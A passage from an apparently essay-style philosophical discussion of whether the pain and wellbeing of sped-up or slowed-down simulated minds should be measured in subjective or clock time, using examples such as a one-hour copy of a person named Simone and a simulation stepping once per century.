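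*The Subject in Subjective Time* appeals to intuition with an arcade game from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, in which a player lives a whole life in a few minutes. Few people who woke from such a game and learned that everyone they had loved was in it would agree that those years counted for only a few minutes of wellbeing. Waking with false memories of a long life seems quite different, because the remembered years never happened.

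The thesis admits it is hard to find a principle behind this intuition. Imagining the game from the player's point of view also means imagining it year by year, which already favours subjective time. But measuring by the clock also has consequences that are hard to accept. If Simone was in severe pain for ten years, the one-hour copy goes through all of it in about seven and a half minutes. On Mogensen's view, the copy's pain would be no worse than seven and a half minutes of equally intense pain in an ordinary person, even though the copy had lived through thousands of despairing nights.

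The case against felt duration is stronger for accidents and comparisons between species than for uniformly speeded-up minds. In those first two cases, we know only that some processes are faster, and those processes may have nothing to do with pain. But a copy of a mind run at a different speed repeats all the activity that produced the original's pain.

### One step a century

Slowing a mind down tests the same ideas as speeding it up. Suppose that a computer simulates Simone in time steps of 0.1 ms but carries out only one step every hundred years. One second of her life would take a million years. If the computer had started at the Big Bang, she would have lived for less than four hours by now.

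According to the argument for survival, a greatly slowed system would still have a mind, because its steps would depend on one another as before and keep the same order and relative timing. Most people will find this hard to believe, because nothing happens for nearly all of each century. In the Churchlands' dark room, a slowly waved magnet gives off electromagnetic waves that nobody can see, and a slow mind might likewise be real but undetectable. But the waves are invisible because human eyes respond only to certain absolute frequencies, so the example also shows that some effects depend on speed. Anyone who rejects the slow mind would have to explain why experience is one of those effects.

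Measuring pain by the clock gives strange results here. Half a second of pain would take 5,000 steps, or 500,000 years. If the pain filled all that time, one slow computer would contain more than 6,000 human lifetimes of constant agony, though only half a second's worth if measured by subjective time.

Someone who prefers clock time can avoid this by counting only the time when the processor is working. If each step takes one microsecond, the pain lasts for 5 milliseconds, just as it would if the same processor ran the steps without pausing. Mogensen notes that if experience comes in short bursts, it might fill the same amount of time in each run of Simone's life. But the computer's memory holds the last state throughout each century of waiting, and Mogensen suggests that consciousness might work like a screen that shows a fixed image until the next refresh. If a stored state of pain hurt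 for as long as the memory held it, the waiting would count towards the pain's duration.

A silicon neuron could not pause in this way, because it has no steps to pause between. To run that slowly, all its currents would have to shrink by a factor of about 30 trillion. A 200 pF membrane held 10 mV above rest would leak about one electron every 14 hours, and no real insulator could stop other leaks from draining it much sooner. An analog mind that slow is possible only in theory, but it would be changing throughout the century.

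The intuition that a very slow system could not feel anything may only reflect the speed at which people live. To a mind running a million times faster than ours, a person's half-second wince would seem to last almost six days, but that mind would be wrong to conclude that the person felt nothing.
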